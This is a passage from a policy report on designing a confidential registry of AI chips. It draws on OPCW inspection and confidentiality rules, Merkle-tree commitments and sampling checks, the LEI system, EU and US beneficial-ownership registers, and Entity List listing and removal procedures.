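OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which is part of the treaty, limits what the Secretariat may collect and who may see it. Inspectors may ask only for data they need, and may not record unrelated things they happen to notice. Staff see confidential files only if their work requires it. Where possible, the files must not directly identify the factory they describe. A government gets 30 days' notice before a staff member is cleared to read confidential information about activities on its territory.

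The Policy on Confidentiality of the OPCW (2017) sets out the detailed rules and sorts confidential information into three levels. A detailed list of a company's customers and the quantities each one bought would normally go in the highest level. In most inspections, inspectors can read such a list at the factory and leave it there. The equivalent of this list in a chip registry is the end-user field.

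However, the annex requires the Secretariat to send members' declarations routinely to the other members. The rules therefore protect a company's information from competitors and the public, but not from rival governments. If a chip registry copied them, the United States and China would read each other's declarations. Neither seems likely to accept that for data centres used for military or intelligence work.

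### What inspectors may see

Any member of the treaty can request a "challenge inspection" of another member's territory. The inspection can take place at any suspected facility, declared or not, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains. To protect the host country's secrets, the treaty provides for "managed access", in which the host and the inspectors negotiate what the inspectors may see.

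The rules are in Part X of the treaty's verification annex, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also let the inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random instead of showing them every building. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden has nothing to do with chemical weapons, for instance by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

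This approach would suit a data centre well. The operator could turn off the screens and cover the network equipment, then let inspectors choose 20 racks and read the serial numbers on the chips. The inspectors would learn nothing about the models that ran there. If they also wanted attestation, the chips would have to be on, but the operator could first remove its own work from them.

The time limits would work less well for AI chips than for chemical plants, because a few dozen chips can be driven away in a car. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors enter the country and can take up to 108 hours after they enter to let them into the site. Within 12 hours of their arrival in the country, the host must start recording vehicles that leave the site. Inspectors may check vehicles at the exits, but personal passenger cars are exempt.

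There is also little experience with challenge inspections. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) described such a request as "uncharted territory", more than two decades after the treaty took effect. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a review of security treaties for lessons about AI, nevertheless lists the OPCW's power to make these inspections among the measures that played "crucial roles". The power may have deterred cheating without being used, but that is hard to demonstrate.

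### When a secret leaks

The OPCW's confidentiality policy sets out what happens after a suspected leak:

1. A member state complains in writing to the Director-General, who heads the Secretariat and must investigate. The Director-General must also act without a complaint if there are reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.
2. If the evidence supports a case against an employee, the Director-General can restrict that person's access or suspend them while the investigation continues.
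3. The Director-General writes a full report for the people directly involved, and a version without the secret details for other members that ask.
4. If the report confirms a breach, the Director-General disciplines the employee. In serious cases, the Director-General can lift the employee's immunity so that a national court can hear the case.
5. A state that is unhappy with the report can ask for a hearing before the Confidentiality Commission, which has 20 members, four from each of five world regions.

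The Commission starts with mediation. If that fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations. It can make a binding decision only in a dispute between two states, and only if both agree to be bound.

An accused employee is treated fairly well. The Director-General must tell the employee about the investigation in writing, let them see the full report, and clear them explicitly if there was no breach. The company whose secrets leaked is in a weaker position. It can't file a complaint itself, so it has to persuade its government to file one. Under the annex, the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, and the policy leaves compensation to national governments. A firm could therefore lose its customer list to a competitor, prove who was responsible, and still receive no compensation.

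The procedure also covers only leaks, so it would not help a cancer institute whose chips the registry listed under a blacklisted company's name.

### Committing to a list without showing it

Arms-control researchers have also looked for ways to keep a declaration's contents from the rival government itself. In talks with North Korea, the United States wanted a complete list of nuclear sites at the start. North Korea could expect the list to be used for targeting if the talks failed. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes that North Korea first hand over a short code that commits it to a complete list without revealing the sites, then reveal them one at a time as the talks and inspections progress.

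The code is a cryptographic commitment that relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a code of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same text always gives the same code, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two texts that give the same code, or recover a text from its code if the text is hard to guess.

Suppose a custodian has four chips to declare. For each chip, it generates a long random number, called a salt, and hashes it together with the chip's entry. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

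| What the custodian hashes | Result |
|---|---|
| Entry 1 with salt 1 | 3F |
| Entry 2 with salt 2 | A2 |
| Entry 3 with salt 3 | 7C |
| Entry 4 with salt 4 | E8 |
| 3F with A2 | 51 |
| 7C with E8 | B9 |
| 51 with B9 | D4 |

The last hash, D4, is the root, and the custodian publishes only that. Computer scientists call the whole structure a Merkle tree.

Later, an inspector asks about chip 4. The custodian reveals entry 4, salt 4 and two other hashes, 7C and 51. The inspector hashes the entry with its salt to get E8, hashes 7C with E8 to get B9, and hashes 51 with B9 to get D4. Since D4 matches the published root, entry 4 must have been on the original list. If the custodian had since changed the location recorded in the entry, the result would not have matched. The inspector learns nothing about the other three entries.

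With four chips, the proof takes two further hashes, and each doubling of the list adds one. A list of 131,072 (2¹⁷) entries needs 17 further hashes, which total 544 bytes at 256 bits each. A list of the world's 20 million AI chips would need 25.

### Why each entry needs a salt

When the inspector checked chip 4, the custodian had to reveal 7C, the hash of chip 3's entry. Without a salt, the inspector could guess the entry's contents, hash each guess and look for a match. Serial numbers often run in sequence, so there may not be many to try. With 100,000 possible serial numbers, 1,000 possible owners and 500 possible sites, there are 50 billion combinations. A computer that makes a billion guesses a second would try them all in 50 seconds.

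Philippe and colleagues therefore include a random number, called a salt, in each entry. A guesser would have to find the right salt as well as the right entry, and a 256-bit salt has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Each chip needs its own salt because the custodian reveals the salt when it opens an entry, and if all the chips shared one, the other entries would then be easy to guess.

### Opening part of an entry, or an empty one

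A country can also reveal one part of an entry and keep the rest secret. In Philippe and colleagues' example of a weapons store, the entry's outer layer gives the site's type, location and status, along with a hash of an inner layer that lists the warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium. The country commits to both layers at once but can wait until just before an inspection to reveal the inner one.

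For a chip, the outer layer could hold the serial number, the model and whether the chip may be shipped, and the inner layer could hold the owner, site and end user. A customs officer would need only the outer layer. The inner layer would need its own salt, since its contents would be just as easy to guess.

The North Korean tree would also let the country prove that a location was not on its list. Philippe and colleagues lay a grid of 151,200 points over the country and give each point a place in the tree. They expect only 100 to 200 sites, so most places would hold a commitment to "nothing here". If the United States suspected a location, North Korea could open the commitment for that point and show whether it had declared a site there, without revealing any others.

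A chip registry could give every serial number a place in each country's tree. If police seized a smuggled chip, each country could then show whether it had declared that chip. A tree with room for 33 million chips would take about 2 gigabytes, so storage would not be an obstacle.

Chips change hands much more often than missile bases move, so each country would have to publish a new root regularly, perhaps every month. Philippe and colleagues suggest signing each root together with a hash of the previous one, so that a country cannot secretly change its past declarations.

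The main technical risk is that a hash function may become less secure over time. Researchers have produced two different documents with the same code under SHA-1, an older hash function. A country that could do the same might prepare two inventories with the same code and decide later which one to show. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several hash functions so that the commitment remains binding as long as one of them remains secure. Long-term secrecy is less of a problem for chips than for weapons, because most chips will be scrap within about six years.

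Opening individual entries does not show a total. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) combines commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. With such a proof, a country could show that its committed list had fewer than 100,000 chips listed under one owner without opening any entries.

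### Checking that the list is true and complete

A commitment proves only what a country declared and when. The country could commit to a list that omits a secret data centre or includes chips that don't exist, and every proof would still be valid. Someone has to compare the list with the actual hardware.

Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips but has moved 2,000 of them, or 2%, to a secret site. Inspectors choose 150 entries at random, the country opens them, and the inspectors go to look for the chips. By the same formula as in Shavit's scheme, the chance that they pick at least one missing chip is

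1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

The length of the list makes almost no difference. If 2% of a million chips were missing, 150 entries would still be enough.

This test would not find chips that the country never listed. To find those, inspectors need a list from another source, such as the manufacturers. If manufacturers had sold 102,000 chips into the country, and none had been resold abroad or scrapped, a declaration of 100,000 would be 2,000 short. The country could hide the gap by adding 2,000 invented serial numbers. But inspectors could pick 150 serial numbers from the manufacturers' list and ask the country to open those entries. The country would have no entries for the missing chips, so the chance of catching it would again be about 95%.

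Honest mistakes make this harder. Suppose 0.5% of entries fail to match for innocent reasons. The table shows how often inspectors would raise an alarm against an honest country, and against one that had also moved 2% of its chips.

| Entries checked | Mismatches needed for an alarm | Honest country | Country that moved 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1 | 53% | 98% |
| 150 | 4 | Under 1% | 52% |
| 600 | 8 | About 1% | 98% |

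If inspectors accused a country over a single mismatch, they would accuse honest countries about half the time. The fairest of these rules requires four times as many checks. Even under that rule, an alarm should lead to questions before any adverse action, because some honest countries would still trigger one.

The country must not be able to predict which chips the inspectors will pick. *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), written by Tamara Patton and Pavel Podvig for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes a solution for missile silos. A country would protect its declaration cryptographically, and a public random number generator would select which silos it had to show to satellites as empty. For chips, the custodian would publish its root on Monday and pick chips using a random number released on Tuesday. In a tree of 131,072 entries, 17 coin tosses would pick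 a chip, with each toss choosing the left or right branch.

Comparing declarations with manufacturers' totals would show a smuggled chip as missing from the country that bought it, not from the country where it ended up. The comparison therefore works only if nearly every buying country takes part and if sellers and resellers report exports accurately.

Experience with nuclear weapons also suggests that a system built around declared sites will miss secret ones. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the older IAEA inspection system had repeatedly failed in this way. The IAEA investigated undeclared nuclear facilities in four countries. It learned about those in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had special powers after the 1991 Gulf War. A chip registry would probably also need outside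 tips, and rules for checking them before anyone acts on them.

### How chips differ from warheads and chemicals

Baker is cautiously optimistic about applying these methods to chips. Nearly all countries have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Declaring the location of a data centre should be no harder. Baker also found no known major failures in the strongest inspection systems. That is encouraging, but only a few attempts to cheat are known, and undetected violations would not appear in the record.

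The number of sites is a bigger problem than the number of chips, because inspectors can check a sample of the chips. Baker roughly estimates that inspections would cost no more than those for nuclear material, assuming that only data centres need them. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, share Scher and Thiergart's concern about training runs split among many sites, so they assume that inspectors will have to cover small data centres too. They still think that, with a serious effort, countries could verify rules on data-centre computing within a few years. They are much less hopeful about AI in mobile devices such as weapons, partly because armed forces would not want inspectors near such devices.

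Chips are also easier to move without leaving evidence. Uranium enrichment centrifuges scatter particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, and the chemical weapons treaty lets inspectors take samples of air and soil. Baker knows of no equivalent for AI. Someone could remove 2,000 chips from a hall the day before an inspection and leave no residue to sample. However, inspectors could count new chips at a handful of factories, whereas uranium comes from many places.

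Civilian use affects how much inspection owners will tolerate. A government owns its warheads and can agree to inspections on its own behalf, but most AI chips belong to companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which also covers a civilian industry, requires members to avoid hampering economic development. Baker expects countries to accept less expense and disruption for AI than for nuclear weapons, at least until they take the risks as seriously. He recommends that countries start with a limited system and expand it later, since each of the strongest nuclear inspection systems replaced a weaker one.

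## Registers of companies: legal entity identifiers and beneficial owners

To add up one owner's chips, custodians must recognise that Example Cloud Ltd and Example Cloud Pte are the same company and, if it is a shell, find out who is behind it. Financial regulators have long had the same trouble with the firms they supervise. They created the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a code that identifies one firm anywhere in the world. Governments also set up registers of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company.

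### How the LEI system works

G20 leaders endorsed the legal entity identifier (LEI) in 2012, mainly so that regulators could see which firms were party to which financial deals. Each LEI is a code of 20 letters and digits, linked to a short public record of the firm's official name, headquarters, place of legal formation, and the dates when the record was created and last changed. No firm may have more than one LEI, so two custodians that recorded LEIs could easily tell whether their records referred to the same company.

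Three tiers of organisations run the system:

- The Regulatory Oversight Committee, whose members are regulators, central banks and other public authorities, sets policy under a charter.
- The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a non-profit in Switzerland, writes the technical standards, accredits the issuers and keeps a central copy of every record.
- Accredited local issuers register firms, check their details and renew their records.

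The system is only partly federated, because local issuers collect the records but GLEIF publishes all of them in one free database. Publishing them this way does little harm when the records contain only names and addresses. A chip registry could borrow the LEI's rules for sharing control but would have to store its data differently.

### Who votes

The charter of the Regulatory Oversight Committee (2020) lets any public authority join if it commits to the system's principles. Each member sends one representative to the plenary, which makes the final decisions. Because the members are authorities and not countries, a country with a central bank and two financial regulators could have three representatives. The charter invites such authorities to coordinate but doesn't limit how many from one country can join.

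An executive committee of up to 23 members carries out most of the work. The charter's initial allocation gives five seats to each of four regions and three to international bodies. A region's five members must come from at least two jurisdictions, so one country could hold four of them. Africa, the Middle East, Oceania, and Central and South America together count as one region, with as many seats as North America. If a chip registry copied this allocation, many of the countries that most need computing power would have to share five seats.

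The committee tries to decide by consensus. A member that objects can delay a decision for a short, fixed period and ask the chair to look for an alternative, but it can't block the decision forever because the committee may vote as a last resort. A proposal then needs a geographically balanced majority. A chip registry would need a similar rule, since a government accused of letting chips reach smugglers would have a strong reason to object. The registry should probably also stop members from voting on complaints against themselves.

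The committee reviews the foundation's major decisions, can order audits and ask for directors to be removed, and can replace the foundation altogether. GLEIF's board consists of industry representatives and independent members, and at least two committee members attend without a vote, according to GLEIF's *ROC Observers*. This arrangement gives industry a role in running the system while public authorities keep control.

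Committee members may use confidential information from their oversight work only for that purpose, but the charter makes an exception for their duties under national law. The charter creates no legal rights or obligations, and a member can leave by sending a letter. These terms are adequate for a public list of companies but would be too weak for a chip registry. If a government gave its own companies a competitor's end-user data, the competitor would need a treaty or a national law to rely on.

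The charter allowed the committee to start work only once 11 authorities had joined, including at least three each from North America, Europe and Asia and two from the remaining region. A similar threshold would work well for a chip registry, because it would reassure governments that they would not be exposing their own companies' records while their rivals stayed out.

### Accrediting issuers, and removing them

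GLEIF's *Master Agreement* (2024), the contract it signs with each issuer, requires GLEIF to accredit any applicant that meets the published criteria. An issuer can't register firms until it has at least provisional accreditation. The contract initially lasts three years and renews automatically for three more, but GLEIF checks every year that the issuer still qualifies.

GLEIF can also audit an issuer on site, usually with about four weeks' notice. Auditors may look only at information relevant to the contract and may not install software. The issuer can keep them out of areas where they might see customers' confidential data. These limits resemble managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

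If GLEIF thinks an issuer has broken an important term, the normal procedure is as follows:

1. GLEIF writes to the issuer with the facts and the exact clauses at issue.
2. The issuer has a reasonable time to reply, up to 30 business days.
3. If they still disagree, GLEIF explains what remains in dispute and allows up to 15 more business days to put it right.
4. If the issuer doesn't fix the problem, GLEIF can end the contract immediately. The issuer can take the dispute to mediation and then arbitration.

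GLEIF can cut the deadline to five business days in an emergency. It can also choose a milder penalty, such as restricting the issuer's right to register new firms. The issuer can use the same procedure against GLEIF.

This gives issuers due process and would be a good model for disputes between a chip registry and its custodians. It doesn't protect registrants, who are not parties to the contract, so a registry would need separate rules for them, much as governments need rules for appeals against sanctions.

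An issuer that leaves must transfer its codes and data as GLEIF instructs and keep its supporting documents available for five more years. This rule suits a chip registry better than the one in the gun registry design, which lets a county leave by destroying its key. But it would be hard to enforce against a government, which could ignore an arbitrator's order more easily than a private company can.

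### How the rules limit fees

Issuers must run their LEI business on a non-profit basis and may not force customers to buy other services with an LEI. GLEIF's *Master Agreement Appendix 10* (2025) sets out how to estimate the costs that fees may cover. An issuer doubles its own direct costs to allow for overheads, and adds 25% to its payments to outside suppliers and, in some cases, to related companies.

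Suppose an issuer spends $300,000 on its own staff and computers and $200,000 on outside services. Its estimated total cost is

2 × $300,000 + 1.25 × $200,000 = $850,000

If it expects 17,000 registrations and renewals, it can charge an average of $50 for each. An independent auditor or another approved outsider must confirm that it complied in the previous year.

The formula limits what an issuer can charge, but it doesn't reward saving money. An issuer can collect two dollars in fees for each extra dollar of its own direct costs. Competition probably does more to discourage waste, because a firm can move its code to a cheaper issuer.

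GLEIF gets most of its income from a fee that issuers pay for each code. It sets the fee annually in consultation with the committee and can't change it during the year. A chip registry could charge for each chip instead of each owner, so small owners would pay less. At $1 per chip per year, a university with 64 chips would pay $64, and the 20 million chips shipped by late 2025 would bring in about $20 million if all were registered and still in use.

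### Moving or challenging a record

A firm can move its record to another issuer and keep the same code. It might do so if it has moved its headquarters or if no local issuer existed when it first registered. GLEIF's *Master Agreement Appendix 05* (2018) requires the issuer's contract with the firm to apply a fee schedule that includes the terms for transfers, so the firm can see them before it signs.

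Letting chip owners choose any custodian for their records would allow honest companies to leave one that protected their data badly, but it would be risky because smugglers could look for the custodian with the weakest checks. A registry could let owners choose only among custodians approved for the country where the chips are, and require the new custodian to check the chips again before accepting the record.

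Anyone who thinks an LEI entry is wrong can challenge it. According to GLEIF's *Global LEI Data Quality Report* (2026), challenges took an average of four days to close in February 2026, down from seven in January. That is fast, but the figure doesn't show how many challenges led to a correction. Checking a company's name against an official register is also much simpler than finding out who has a missing chip.

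Challenges from outsiders work because the records are public. A bank that notices an outdated address can report it. In a confidential chip registry, hardly anyone but the registrant could spot a mistake, and the registrant could do so only if it had a right to see its own entry. None of the three texts of the Chip Security Act gives registrants that right.

### Why so many records are out of date

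By the end of June 2026, the system had more than 3.35 million codes, of which over 3.1 million were active, according to GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026). But "active" only means that the firm has not closed. A record lapses if the firm doesn't renew it regularly. LEI Worldwide, a company that sells LEIs, calculated from GLEIF's statistics that 38% of active codes had lapsed in April 2026. At that rate, about 1.2 million active codes would have lapsed.

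| Country | Share of active codes that had lapsed, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | 60% |
| United Kingdom | 55% |
| France | 44% |
| World | 38% |
| Germany | 22% |
| India | 15% |

*LEI Statistics*, from the accredited issuer RapidLEI, gives a matching figure, with 62% of LEIs not lapsed in October 2025. GLEIF's *The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) in Q2 2026* (2026) reports an overall renewal rate of 57.1%.

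LEI Worldwide suggests that American and British records lapse so often because many sellers there compete to issue codes rather than keep them up to date. This is doubtful because GLEIF lists the United States among its least competitive markets. LEI Worldwide argues more convincingly that Indian firms renew because India's central bank ties LEIs to continuing banking obligations.

A chip registry would probably have the same problem. Owners will register if they have to in order to buy chips, but many will forget later updates unless something else depends on them, such as warranty service or permission to buy more. Even then, a lapsed entry would be weak evidence of smuggling. If 38% of entries for 20 million chips lapsed, officials would have 7.6 million to look into.

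GLEIF's own quality measure had an average score of 99.99 in February 2026, so it evidently gives little or no weight to lapses. A chip registry could report similarly good scores while many of its entries listed the wrong owner.

LEI records can also name a firm's parent companies, which would help to connect Example Cloud Ltd with Example Cloud Pte. RapidLEI reports that 90% of records have complete parent information, but this includes firms that gave an accepted reason for naming no parent. Parents in LEI records are also always companies, so if a smuggler owned a shell company directly, the shell company's record could be complete and accurate without identifying the smuggler.

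### The people behind a company

A beneficial ownership register is a government list of the people who own or control each company, as declared by the company itself. A chip registry could use one to discover that ten companies buying chips under different names and addresses all belonged to one person. This would not work if each company named a different relative or paid stand-in as its owner, so investigators would still need bank records or tips to check the declarations.

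Members of the public originally had to show a "legitimate interest" to read beneficial ownership registers in the European Union, according to Transparency International EU's *EU legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026). A 2018 directive opened the registers to everyone, but in November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that change invalid.

### Why the court ended general public access

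The case came from Luxembourg, which had put much of its register online under a 2019 law. A company and the owner of another company asked the register's operator to restrict access to their information, and sued when it refused. The Luxembourg judges referred the question to the Court of Justice, where it became cases C-37/20 and C-601/20.

The court relied on the rights to private life and to the protection of personal data. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Anti-money-laundering directive* (2022), its press release on the ruling, summarises its reasoning, which had four main steps:

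1. **Seriousness.** Public access was a serious intrusion. As PwC's *EU money laundering directive* explains, it let an unlimited number of people learn about an owner's finances, then keep the data and pass it on.
2. **Purpose.** Preventing money laundering was important enough to justify even a serious intrusion, and openness could help.
3. **Necessity.** The EU had not shown that it needed to admit everyone. The European Commission argued that "legitimate interest" was hard to define, but the court did not accept this as a reason to abandon the condition.
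4. **Proportionality.** Opening the registers to everyone intruded on owners much more than the earlier rule had, and the extra benefit in fighting money laundering did not make up for it.

Governments could use the same steps to decide who sees each field of a chip registry. Publishing the address of a hospital's data centre, for example, would fail the necessity step. It might occasionally help someone find a stolen chip, but a service that confirmed whether a serial number was valid would help almost as much and reveal far less.

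The ruling struck down access "in all cases" by any member of the public. Open Ownership's *Statement on Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) judgement* (2022) points out that the court did not say public access can never be justified. The ruling protected people who own companies, rather than the companies themselves. Most entries in a chip registry would name a company, a chip model and a building, which are usually not personal data, so the ruling would give little help to a cloud company worried about its client list.

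The charter would have to protect such companies explicitly. GLEIF's contract with issuers offers a precedent, since it defines personal data to include information about companies as well as people. A chip registry could use the same definition and add stricter rules for end users and sites.

### Access by legitimate interest

After the ruling, EU countries set different rules on who could see their registers of beneficial owners. Lamb, who runs a company that sells register data, writes in *What's going on with UBO registers* that Poland kept its register public, while Cyprus restricted access to authorities and to businesses legally required to check their customers. A small majority of countries gave access to people who could show a legitimate interest.

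Article 12 of the European Union's Directive 2024/1640, *Specific access rules to beneficial ownership registers for persons with legitimate interest* (2024), sets a common rule that opens the registers to anyone with a legitimate interest in preventing money laundering, terrorist financing or the crimes behind them. Under the directive's interim rules, these people can see an owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence and stake in the company, but not a home address.

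Under the European Union's *Procedure for the verification and mutual recognition of a legitimate interest* (2024), Article 13, the register considers the applicant's occupation and, in most cases, their connection with the particular company. The European Union's *Exceptions to the access rules to beneficial ownership registers* (2024), Article 15, allows an owner's details to be hidden if disclosure would create a disproportionate risk of, for example, kidnapping, blackmail or violence.

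The table shows how a chip registry might adapt these grades of access.

| Reader | Access under the EU rules | Possible access to a chip registry |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities that fight money laundering | Everything, immediately and free | Investigators see full entries for a stated case |
| Banks and others that must check customers | Information for those checks | Sellers confirm who controls a prospective buyer |
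| Journalists, campaigners and academics who work on money laundering | Owners and their stakes, without a separate case for each company | Owners and national totals, but no sites or end users |
| Others with a legitimate interest | Companies they have a connection with | A buyer of a used server confirms that the seller owns it |
| General public | No guaranteed access | Totals for each country |

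Officials should have to give a reason for each search of a chip registry, because chip owners have to worry about misuse by governments as well as by criminals. The registry should therefore not copy Article 11 of the European Union's *General rules regarding access to beneficial ownership registers by competent authorities* (2024), which gives authorities "immediate, unfiltered, direct and free access". That level of access makes sense if the main danger is a criminal who reads the register to find a rich target.

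### How far the rules applied in 2026

According to eucrim's *New Anti-Money Laundering Directive (AMLD 6)*, countries were supposed to have the first access rules in place by 10 July 2025 and further rules on the registers by 10 July 2026. Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules* reports that Malta introduced its version in 2025, but some countries missed the first deadline and the Commission gave them two months to respond. Boffa's *EU Commission may open new cases against states lagging on registry access* reports that the Commission was considering legal action against countries that had still not finished.

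Practice still varied between countries in 2026. Kyckr's *EU UBO register access*, a guide from Lamb's company, says that Denmark had put much of the directive into national law, while Czechia had closed its public register completely on 17 December 2025 until its new procedures were ready. The requirement that registers answer requests within 12 working days took effect only on 10 November 2026. Countries have until July 2027 to apply the rest of the directive.

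### The objection from journalists

Campaigners objected to the ruling at once. Access Info (2022) wrote that it had sent "shockwaves" through anti-corruption groups. Journalists investigating hidden wealth often don't know in advance which company matters. They may need to search thousands of entries for one name, and could not do this if they had to justify each request.

The court had partly anticipated the objection. In a passage quoted in Transparency International's *Legitimate interest 2.0*, it accepted that journalists and civil society groups concerned with money laundering have a legitimate interest in the information. The directive turned this into a presumption. Once a register has confirmed what they do, journalists, campaigners and academics in this field get general access without needing a connection to a particular company. Open Ownership, in *European Union takes important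 steps towards standardised and interoperable beneficial ownership information*, expects them to get the full dataset, including past owners.

This is a good answer in law, but it does not help a reporter whose country has closed its register or has no working application procedure. It also depends on what the reporter is investigating. A journalist looking into chip smuggling would have to show a link with money laundering or an underlying crime. That may be easy in a case with forged papers and hidden payments, but difficult at the start, when there is only a rumour. A chip registry's rules could remove this requirement by naming diversion as a valid subject.

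### The US register that lost most of its companies

The United States tried a register that was closed to the public. The Corporate Transparency Act, a 2021 law that took effect in 2024, required many small and medium-sized companies to name anyone who had substantial control of them or owned at least 25%. Holland & Knight's *What Happened To FinCEN's Corporate Transparency Act?* explains that FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit, maintained the database and that only authorised users, such as law enforcement and intelligence agencies, could search it.

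Business groups argued that Congress had no power to demand this information. A federal court in Alabama agreed in March 2024, but its order covered only the plaintiffs. A Texas court blocked the law nationwide that December. Mondaq's *CTA UPDATE* reports that an appeals court reversed the Alabama decision in December 2025. The appeals court held that Congress may regulate anonymous business dealings, and that a "uniform and limited reporting requirement" does not on its face violate the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches.

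This suggests that an American register of chip owners would probably survive a similar challenge, since buying AI chips is plainly a commercial activity. It is a weaker guide to whether location checks would survive, because a company reveals much less by reporting its owners than it would if officials could track its hardware every month.

By the time of the appeal ruling, the Treasury had already exempted most companies. In March 2025 it stopped requiring reports from American companies and about American owners. Only about 20,000 foreign companies still had to report, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. In August 2026 the Treasury announced in *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) that the exemption was permanent and that it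 would delete the information Americans had already supplied. Senator Warren criticised the change as risky, according to The Daily Record's *Trump administration finalizes ownership reporting exemption for US firms* (2026).

The Act remains in force, and the National Law Review's *Corporate Transparency Act Update* notes that a later administration could bring the reports back. On 5 October 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to the Act (Pinner, 2026, *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*). On 27 October, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn the exemption. They argue that the Treasury had no authority to exempt 99.9% of the companies the law covered (Dickinson Wright, 2026, *Is The Corporate Transparency Act Making A Comeback?*).

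A smuggler can therefore set up an American company to buy chips without telling FinCEN who owns it. Even the original Act would not have covered the Malaysian shell company in the CNAS case unless the company had registered to do business in the United States. A chip registry would have to ask buyers who their beneficial owners are, or require sellers to ask.

The registry could also lose its records, as FinCEN's database is about to. The Chip Security Act makes Commerce's record optional, so a future Secretary could stop updating it without having to exempt anyone. To make the record last, Congress could require Commerce to keep it, limit the power to grant exemptions, and set the date when each entry must be deleted.

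## Export blacklists and sanctions lists: notice, reasons and appeal

Any check on a large registry will flag some honest registrants. Depending on the procedure that follows, they could have to answer a few emails or could lose their whole supply of chips. The nearest precedents are export blacklists and sanctions lists. Officials have put companies and people on these lists for decades, often on secret evidence, and some of those listed have gone to court over it.

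### How often an alarm would be wrong

Assume that a registry covers 1,000,000 chips, that smugglers have diverted 1,000 of them, and that a location check flags 95% of the diverted chips and 0.5% of the rest. These figures are assumptions, not measurements. The check would correctly flag 950 chips. It would also flag 0.5% of the 999,000 honest ones, which is 4,995. The share of flags that were right would be

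950 ÷ (950 + 4,995) ≈ 16%

The other 84% would be false alarms, even though the check is wrong about only one honest chip in 200. Honest chips outnumber diverted ones so heavily that even rare mistakes about them swamp the correct flags. The result therefore depends on how common diversion is:

| Diverted chips per million | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
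| 100 | 95 | About 5,000 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 4,995 | 16% |
| 20,000 | 19,000 | 4,900 | 80% |

In the middle case, if the registry automatically disabled every flagged chip, it would disable about five chips that had not been diverted for each one that had. A flag would therefore be a poor reason to penalise anyone, though it would be a good reason to question the owner.

Running the check twice helps only if the second run fails for different reasons. If the errors were independent, about 903 diverted chips and 25 honest ones would fail both times, so 97% of the remaining flags would be right. But a slow internet connection will probably still be slow the next day. If half the false alarms had a lasting cause like that, about 2,500 honest chips would fail twice, and only 26% of the remaining flags would be right. An auditor's visit would be a better second check because a bad connection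 wouldn't affect it.

False alarms would also come in clusters, because one faulty router could trigger them for all 5,000 chips in a cloud company's building at once. The registry would then need to hear only one owner, which makes a proper hearing cheaper, but that owner could lose its whole business if officials made the wrong decision.

### How BIS puts a company on the Entity List

BIS keeps a blacklist called the Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send a listed company the items named in its entry, and an entry may cover everything under US export control.

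A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides who goes on the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* sets out the committee's rules. Any of these departments can propose a company, and the committee must vote within 30 days unless its members unanimously agree to wait. It can add a company by majority vote. A department that loses the vote can appeal to two higher committees and finally to the president.

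The committee can list a company if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. This standard is much lower than proof. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, the risk can come from circumstances outside the company's control. For instance, if a host government keeps blocking American inspections, BIS may be unable to tell whether a company there is complying, and the committee can list the company for that reason. An honest cloud company could therefore lose its supply of chips because of its government's actions.

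The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also list an address without naming anyone, for example when several listed companies share it. The restrictions then apply to every company that uses the address. That makes sense for an office building full of shell companies, but it would be harsh on a university that rented space in the same data centre as a smuggler.

Neither regulation requires BIS to warn a company before listing it, show it the evidence or hear its side. The company can read the decision in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, along with whatever explanation BIS chooses to publish. Instead of listing a company, BIS can tell individual exporters that they need a licence to supply it. If BIS tells them orally, it must confirm this in writing within two working days, but the regulation doesn't require it to tell the company.

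### How a company gets off the list

A listed company can ask the committee's chair in writing to remove it from the list. BIS added this right to its regulations only in 2008. The committee votes on the request under the same 30-day deadline, but removal requires a unanimous vote, so a single department can block it.

Requiring a unanimous vote instead of a majority can make removal much less likely. Suppose four departments vote, and each independently has an 80% chance of supporting a removal. A majority would approve it 82% of the time, but all four would agree only 41% of the time. In practice departments influence one another, so these numbers are only a rough guide. A department that favours removal can also take a blocked request to a higher committee, which doesn't have to be unanimous, but the company can't do this itself.

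BIS must answer the request in writing, but the answer only has to state the decision and that it is final. The company has no further appeal within the agency. The procedure was the same in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*.

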